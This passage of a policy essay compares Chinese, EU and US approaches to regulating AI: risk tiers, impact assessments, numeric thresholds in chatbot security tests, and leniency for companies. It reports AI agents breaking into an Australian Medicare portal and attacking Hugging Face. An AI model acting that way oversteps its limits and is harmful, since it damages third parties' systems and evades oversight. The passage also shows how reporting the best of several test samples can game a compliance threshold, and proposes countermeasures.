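| Before launch | Company tests security | Permit to provide, plus a security assessment | Conformity assessment and registration |
| After launch | Filing within 10 working days | New permit if changes alter the risks | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
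| Regular audit | At least every two years | At least every two years | No fixed two-year audit |

The EU Act puts the tool in the high-risk tier because it filters and evaluates job applicants. The Act exempts listed systems that do only minor tasks, but not if they profile people, as this one does. The provider of a hiring tool normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. A European provider therefore has to prove much more than the provider of an unlisted tool in China, but it doesn't have to wait for an official's permission.

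If Chinese regulators left the tool off the list, which seems likely given the wording of Article 23, the Chinese draft would be lighter than the EU Act. If they listed it, the draft would be heavier in several respects. The company would need a permit before writing any code, whereas the EU Act generally exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. A foreign company without a Chinese subsidiary could not apply for one. The maximum fine for operating without a permit is 4% of the previous year's revenue, compared with €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the EU's high-risk duties.

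The Chinese draft is lighter than the EU AI Act for most products only if the list is short. A long list would give China a licensing system for AI research, which the EU does not have. The drafters presumably intended a short list, since Akin Gump says the two-part system is meant to avoid excessive burdens, but version 1.0 does not limit the list's length.

Whatever the list contains, the draft is more permissive than the EU Act in one respect. In *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* (2024), the German labour lawyer Wolfgang Däubler concluded that the Act may ban systems that give employees social scores, predict whether they will commit crimes or analyse their emotions. Version 1.0 has no such workplace bans. After an ordinary filing, a company could sell a tool that judged applicants' honesty from their facial expressions, unless the regulator had listed it or another rule prohibited it.

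An organisation's duties also depend on its role. Version 1.0 defines a user as anyone who makes use of AI, so here the user is the employer. But its detailed duties cover only developers and providers, so the employer who sets the cut-off at 70 has almost none. Article 36 gives users the right to demand an explanation, so on a literal reading the employer has that right and the rejected applicant does not. The applicant could still sue the developer or provider, because Article 66 makes them liable for harm when they breach their duties, unless they show that they were not at fault. The EU Act gives employers duties, including human oversight and telling applicants about the system, and lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the employer to explain the system's part in it. Version 3.0's end-user rights may have narrowed the gap, though "end user" could also mean the employer.

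### Are the tiers really about risk?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports risk-based regulation but argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the EU AI Act are not truly based on risk. He says its legislators fixed broad categories in advance instead of judging systems case by case, relied on little empirical evidence, and considered harms without weighing them against benefits.

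The hiring tool shows why it matters that the tiers leave out benefits. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 12% of qualified applicants and the software wrongly rejects 8% (invented figures). Using the software would spare 4 in every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. The EU would still put it in the same tier as a carelessly built rival that wrongly rejects 20%. If the cost of compliance kept both off the market, applicants would be worse off than if only the better tool were sold.

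This criticism is right about the categories but less damaging to the Act as a whole. The careful company has already measured its errors and should find it easier to pass a conformity assessment, so the Act's duties do distinguish the two products to some extent. Error rates also have to be produced before anyone can weigh them, and companies had little reason to publish them before the law required testing. With fixed categories, developers at least know from the first day which rules will apply. Ebers thinks regulators can fix much of the problem through guidelines, standards and updates to the lists, without abandoning the Act.

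The criticism also applies to the negative list. The list is easier to change than a statute, but version 1.0 doesn't require the regulator to publish evidence for an entry or compare a product with the human practice it would replace. The reference to economic and social importance is probably not a way of counting benefits either, because similar wording in the Data Security Law subjects important data to more control.

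*中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, makes a more radical objection. It opposes building China's AI law around a list of risks, arguing that such lists treat AI as uniform and its dangers as if they would all arrive together, so that anxiety drives the law. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system can do (能) and its intelligence (智), and recommends fitting both to the task (事).

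This describes the hiring tool rather well. Software that can sort 10,000 applications in a minute but can't distinguish a career break from a lack of commitment has far more capacity than judgement. The idea would also let a regulator treat the same tool differently when it only ranks applications for a human reader. But "mismatch" is hard to turn into a legal duty. A developer can check whether a product is on a list, but experts could disagree about whether its judgement is adequate for a task. Some harms also don't come from a mismatch, as when an employer deliberately uses a very accurate tool to screen out union members.

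Xu Wei and Zhang Limei take a middle position in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), on what China can learn from the EU. They list rigid regulatory methods among the problems of China's current legislation and recommend adjusting control to the setting where people use AI, while keeping a clear minimum level of safety. This is more workable than starting from mismatch alone, because the minimum would still apply when experts disagreed about the setting. Däubler worries that the EU Act could overburden very small companies and be hard to apply where it is vague. This also favours clear minimum duties, because small companies need more legal advice to follow a rule the more it depends on context.

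Yao Xu of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that rushed AI legislation may fail to keep pace with the technology, and pointed to the EU's 2025 proposal to relax its rules on training data. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties a month later partly supports this warning, because legislators had to amend a central part of their law before it had applied to anyone. But the postponement was due in large part to late standards, and a Chinese regulator would also need standards before it could decide fairly who deserved a permit.

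## Self-regulation, standards and the cost of overregulation

Under the Model AI Law, a company whose product is not on the negative list writes and files its own security assessment. China's rules on generative AI also rely heavily on companies to check their own services or hire testers to do so. Whether these checks protect anyone depends on what the company must examine, how precise the criteria for passing are, and who else sees the results.

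### What an impact assessment involves

Fu's article on algorithm impact assessment, which AliResearch posted in April 2026, comes closest to a statement by Fu alone on this subject. No abstract or summary of it has been found, so Fu's views on who should assess an algorithm, when, against what standard and for which readers are unknown.

Traditional regulation looks for a harmful result, while an assessment regime makes companies record how they build and use an algorithm, and change it if the record shows a problem. Jia's 2024 policy brief argues that algorithms need assessment because their risks depend on context, their workings are hard to explain, and their harms are probabilistic. A job applicant can't tell from a single rejection whether the software discriminates, but a record of 10,000 decisions might show it.

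Jia compares three existing models. Environmental impact assessment requires more study for projects with larger effects, involves the public and compares alternatives. New York University's AI Now Institute based a 2018 proposal for public-sector algorithms on this model. The model is slow, and publishing everything can expose trade secrets. The data protection assessment in EU privacy law drops the comparison of alternatives and lets the company decide whether to publish. Companies have more reason to cooperate with it, but Jia worries about regulatory capture when so few outsiders can see what was agreed.

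Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to answer more than 80 questions about any automated system for administrative decisions before they buy or use it. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four risk levels, and the government publishes the result. Jia objects that a fixed list of questions may miss problems and discourage the learning that assessment is supposed to produce. Canada's model looks the most open of these, but it applies to the government's own systems. A government can refuse to buy software from a company that won't disclose enough, but a regulator dealing with a private chatbot lacks that bargaining power unless a law provides it.

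Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi, who work at institutions tied to China's industry ministry, report in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* (2024) that algorithm impact assessments cover too many kinds of algorithm and use methods that are not transparent enough. They propose sorting algorithms by a quick estimate of risk, then concentrating on complex machine-learning systems and checking their data, results, safeguards and responses to people who exercise their legal rights. This would save effort, but the quick estimate could wrongly exempt a dangerous system from closer study.

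### How a standard turns a duty into a test

China's 2023 measures tell providers of generative AI to take effective steps to improve their training data and output. An engineer can't test for "effective steps". The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, the technical document from February 2024, replaces the phrase with numbers:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
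|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Without the limit in the bottom row, a chatbot could score well by refusing everything. The test described in the Tsinghua and Alibaba paper has at least 4,000 questions and a 95% pass rate. These figures seem to combine the sample size for training data with the threshold for refusals.

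The document is voluntary, but according to the Tsinghua and Alibaba paper, companies have largely put its framework into practice, mainly through model filing. A company that wants its model on the register has a reason to meet the numbers that officials use as a reference. A voluntary national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

Numbers make cheating easier to define but don't prevent it. Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers 89% of the time, just below the threshold, and the company draws 1,000 questions at random from a much larger bank. The number of acceptable answers will average 890, with a standard deviation of

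$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.89 \times 0.11} \approx 9.9$$

so the chatbot will reach 900 about 17% of the time by luck. If the company draws five separate samples and reports only the best, its chance of passing rises to

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^5 \approx 0.61$$

An official who sees one good score can't tell whether the company got four bad ones first. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the questions itself or by requiring companies to register each test before running it.

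Jia likens the document to Canada's questionnaire and defends it as a starting point, because regulators would learn little if companies assessed themselves without guidance, especially where nobody understands the risks yet. Jia doesn't want officials to apply it rigidly, and lists questions it leaves open, including what should follow from its three possible findings ("meets", "does not meet" and "not applicable") and how assessment should connect with filing and risk tiers. For example, a company that fails one item out of dozens needs to know whether it must delay its launch or only write a plan for improvement.

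Question-and-answer tests are also limited in what they can measure, because a chatbot that answers all 1,000 questions properly may still misbehave once its developer gives it a browser and a password.

### Leniency in the Model AI Law

Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law includes incentives meant to encourage companies to regulate themselves. Article 13 sets out a system that combines government management with corporate responsibility, industry self-governance, public supervision and self-discipline by users, but it gives industry bodies no particular powers. The incentives are in four later articles.

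Article 55 requires the national AI regulator to list minor offences that will bring a warning or a meeting instead of a penalty. Article 56 sets up a regulatory sandbox and lets the regulator decide how much to reduce participants' liability. Under Article 62, officials setting a fine must consider whether the company acted deliberately, repaired the damage, notified the regulator, managed its risks properly, and followed standards or obtained certification. The voluntary technical standards therefore carry some legal weight, since ignoring them could increase a later fine.

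Article 69 goes much further. If a company breaks the law but an evaluation finds its compliance system effective, the authorities must treat the breach as minor and impose no administrative punishment. For crimes, prosecutors may decline to approve an arrest or bring charges. A company with annual revenue of 2 billion yuan could be fined up to 4% of revenue, or 80 million yuan, for a serious breach, and a favourable evaluation would reduce that to nothing. People harmed by the breach could still sue under Article 66.

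Some leniency is defensible. A company that expects the same fine whatever precautions it takes has less reason to pay for them, and one that expects a heavy fine for every mistake has a reason to hide mistakes. Article 62 deals with both problems and still lets officials consider how much damage the company did. Article 69, however, has no exception for severe harm, and doesn't say who carries out the evaluation or whether the company must have had its compliance system before the breach. A company might therefore be able to cause severe harm, set up a good compliance system afterwards and avoid the fine.

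### The argument against regulating early

The economic case for restraint is easier to assess as separate claims:

1. Rules written early target the wrong risks, because nobody yet knows how people will use the technology.
2. The cost of compliance falls hardest on new companies.
3. Time spent on compliance lets foreign rivals get ahead.
4. A government should therefore keep early duties light and wait for evidence before adding more.

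None of these claims appears in a traceable statement by Fu. The Tsinghua and Alibaba paper includes the claim about wrong risks and a similar one to the claim about rivals, but it does not cover the cost to new companies.

The paper argues that excitement about AI leads people to treat possible risks as if they had already materialized, which produces excessive and premature regulation. The 2023 draft requirement that chatbots produce accurate output supports this argument.

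But officials corrected the draft before it became binding, so the episode is better evidence for consulting with companies than for waiting to regulate. The paper also says that people are only beginning to understand the risks of advanced AI. If so, nobody can say that early rules address the wrong risks. In mid-2024 the paper described chat and search tools as the most mature uses of large models and advised patience. Two years later, an AI agent broke into a government health portal, which makes that advice look worse.

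The claim about new companies follows largely from their smaller revenue. An assessment that costs 2 million yuan takes 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning 20 million, but 0.002% for a company earning 100 billion. The nearest good evidence comes from privacy law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that half as many new apps entered. Some of the lost apps presumably misused data, so the decline wasn't entirely harmful.

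China's experience with generative AI is more encouraging for small companies. The Tsinghua and Alibaba paper itself places two start-ups, Zhipu and Moonshot, in the country's first tier of model developers alongside Alibaba and Baidu, and both got there under the 2023 measures. We can learn little from two well-funded successes about the companies that gave up, but they do show that the filing requirement didn't close the market to start-ups.

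The paper counts 61 leading models from the United States in 2023, 21 from the EU and 15 from China, and warns that "not developing" is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk. But it attributes China's and Europe's lag to shortages of computing power, data, skilled people and venture capital, and doesn't list regulation among the causes. Europe's second place also doesn't show that strict rules held it back, although the EU AI Act was not yet in force in 2023. A long approval process could still hurt China in a market where models become outdated within months, and the clearest example of such a duty is the Model AI Law's requirement for a permit before development.

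Even if all three claims are correct, they count against some duties much more than others. Very little of the case against early regulation applies to a duty to report serious incidents, because such a duty doesn't require legislators to guess which risk will materialise, costs little for a company that has no incidents, and doesn't delay a launch.

### The American mix

The United States, which has no general federal AI law, is the usual example of restraint. Ling and Ma compare it to a "night watchman" who keeps the environment loose to encourage innovation. Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察*, describe American regulation as flexible and friendly to innovation, and the European framework as strict. Both descriptions of the United States fit the rules that apply before release better than they fit what has happened to companies afterwards.

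Most federal guidance on AI in the US is voluntary. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Jia sees it as a professional body's attempt to influence industry. He or she also notes that impact assessment is less central in the US than in Europe because the US mostly regulates AI sector by sector. Federal agencies have firmer duties for the AI they use themselves. A 2023 draft White House memo separated systems that affect safety from those that affect rights. The Trump administration's 2025 replacement has a single "high-impact" class and still requires impact assessments for it.

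Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. States have made their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The legislature let companies decide most of what their safety policies contain, so this is still self-regulation, but backed by mandatory publication and penalties.

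Enforcement under older laws adds a third layer, and it became much more active in the autumn of 2026. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation into possible violations by both companies. The commission can do this without an AI law because it already has the power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publishes a safety policy and then ignores it may have deceived its customers, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable. But cautious lawyers will then advise companies to promise less, which is a good reason for California to make publication compulsory.

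California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

This arrangement lets a company release a product quickly, but the company may not learn what it should have done until a court rules years later. Light rules can still be expensive for companies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A company with something to lose might well prefer a Chinese filing with a published test to an American investigation that lacks one.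 The European and Chinese systems also punish companies after the fact, so the difference is one of degree.

No comment by Fu on the American approach has surfaced. AliResearch published an article by Gu Dengchen on the characteristics and lessons of that approach in January 2024, and the Tsinghua and Alibaba paper cites it.

### Who knows about the risk, and who has to say so

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the American law professor Andrew Selbst raises the most basic difficulty with letting companies assess themselves. He points out that only the creators of a system have the expertise and information that an assessment needs. They will therefore have some discretion in practice, whatever the law says, and the regime works only if they cooperate willingly. Selbst warns that ordinary business motives, such as making a profit and avoiding liability,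 can undermine a regime that relies on good faith. An engineer who records a danger, for example, may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit.

Assessment has two aims: to make developers deal with harms early and to leave documents that policymakers can learn from. Selbst expects companies' motives to frustrate early prevention in the short term, but thinks the documents can still be useful even when compliance is incomplete. That seems right as long as companies can't choose which documents to keep. The chatbot test above shows how misleading a record is when it contains only the best of five results.

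Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式 AI治理*, starts from the same gap in knowledge but draws a more favourable conclusion about companies. Jiang, an economist and former senior official of the State Council, argues that regulators understand complex, specific settings far less well than the organisations and people working in them, and that businesses have stronger incentives to develop AI than officials have to govern it. Jiang therefore proposes "distributed governance", in which groups with similar aims and abilities form communities, agree on common rules and use technical tools so that members can trust one another. Reputation, competition and the norms of technical communities would encourage participation and compliance.

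This argument is stronger than a company's usual request to be left alone, because a hospital knows things a regulator doesn't, such as which alarms its nurses ignore. Jiang also keeps a role for public authorities where AI causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values. It is hard to decide when a problem is serious enough for them to step in, since the community may be the first to know about it but also the most reluctant to involve an official.

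A 2026 breach is a useful test of both arguments. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government learned of it only in September. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

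The three-month gap supports Selbst's argument, but how strongly depends on when OpenAI found out. If OpenAI knew in June, it plainly failed to show the good faith that self-assessment relies on. If it found out much later, it knew less about its own agent than Selbst assumes, and the problem is closer to the collective ignorance that Jia, Zhao and Fu describe. Better monitoring might have fixed that problem, but more honesty would not have.

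The incident is a problem for Jiang's argument because it happened in someone else's setting. OpenAI could know its agent and the Australian government could know its portal, but neither could judge their combined risk without information from the other. The government also hadn't joined any community whose rules OpenAI had agreed to follow. Jiang's argument works best when the people who bear the risk are inside the organisation that controls the AI, or at least deal with it regularly, but an agent on the open internet can harm strangers. Jiang could fairly answer that a breach of a government system is one of the serious cases left to public authority, but that authority can't act on a breach it hasn't heard about.

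The laws discussed here would have helped less than one might expect. California's reporting duty mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects probably falls outside it. Article 34 of the Model AI Law is broader. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a provincial health portal, the company would have to act immediately and report the incident to the regulator. But the article sets no deadline in days, and apart from the regulator, the company has to inform only its users. The portal's owner is not a user of the agent, so they might hear nothing unless the regulator told them.

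Better drafting could close most of this gap. The law could require a company that discovers its AI has broken into a system to tell the system's owner within 72 hours, and deny Article 69's exemption to any company that misses the deadline. This would not help if the company failed to notice the break-in, so the owners of important systems would still need their own logs and alarms.
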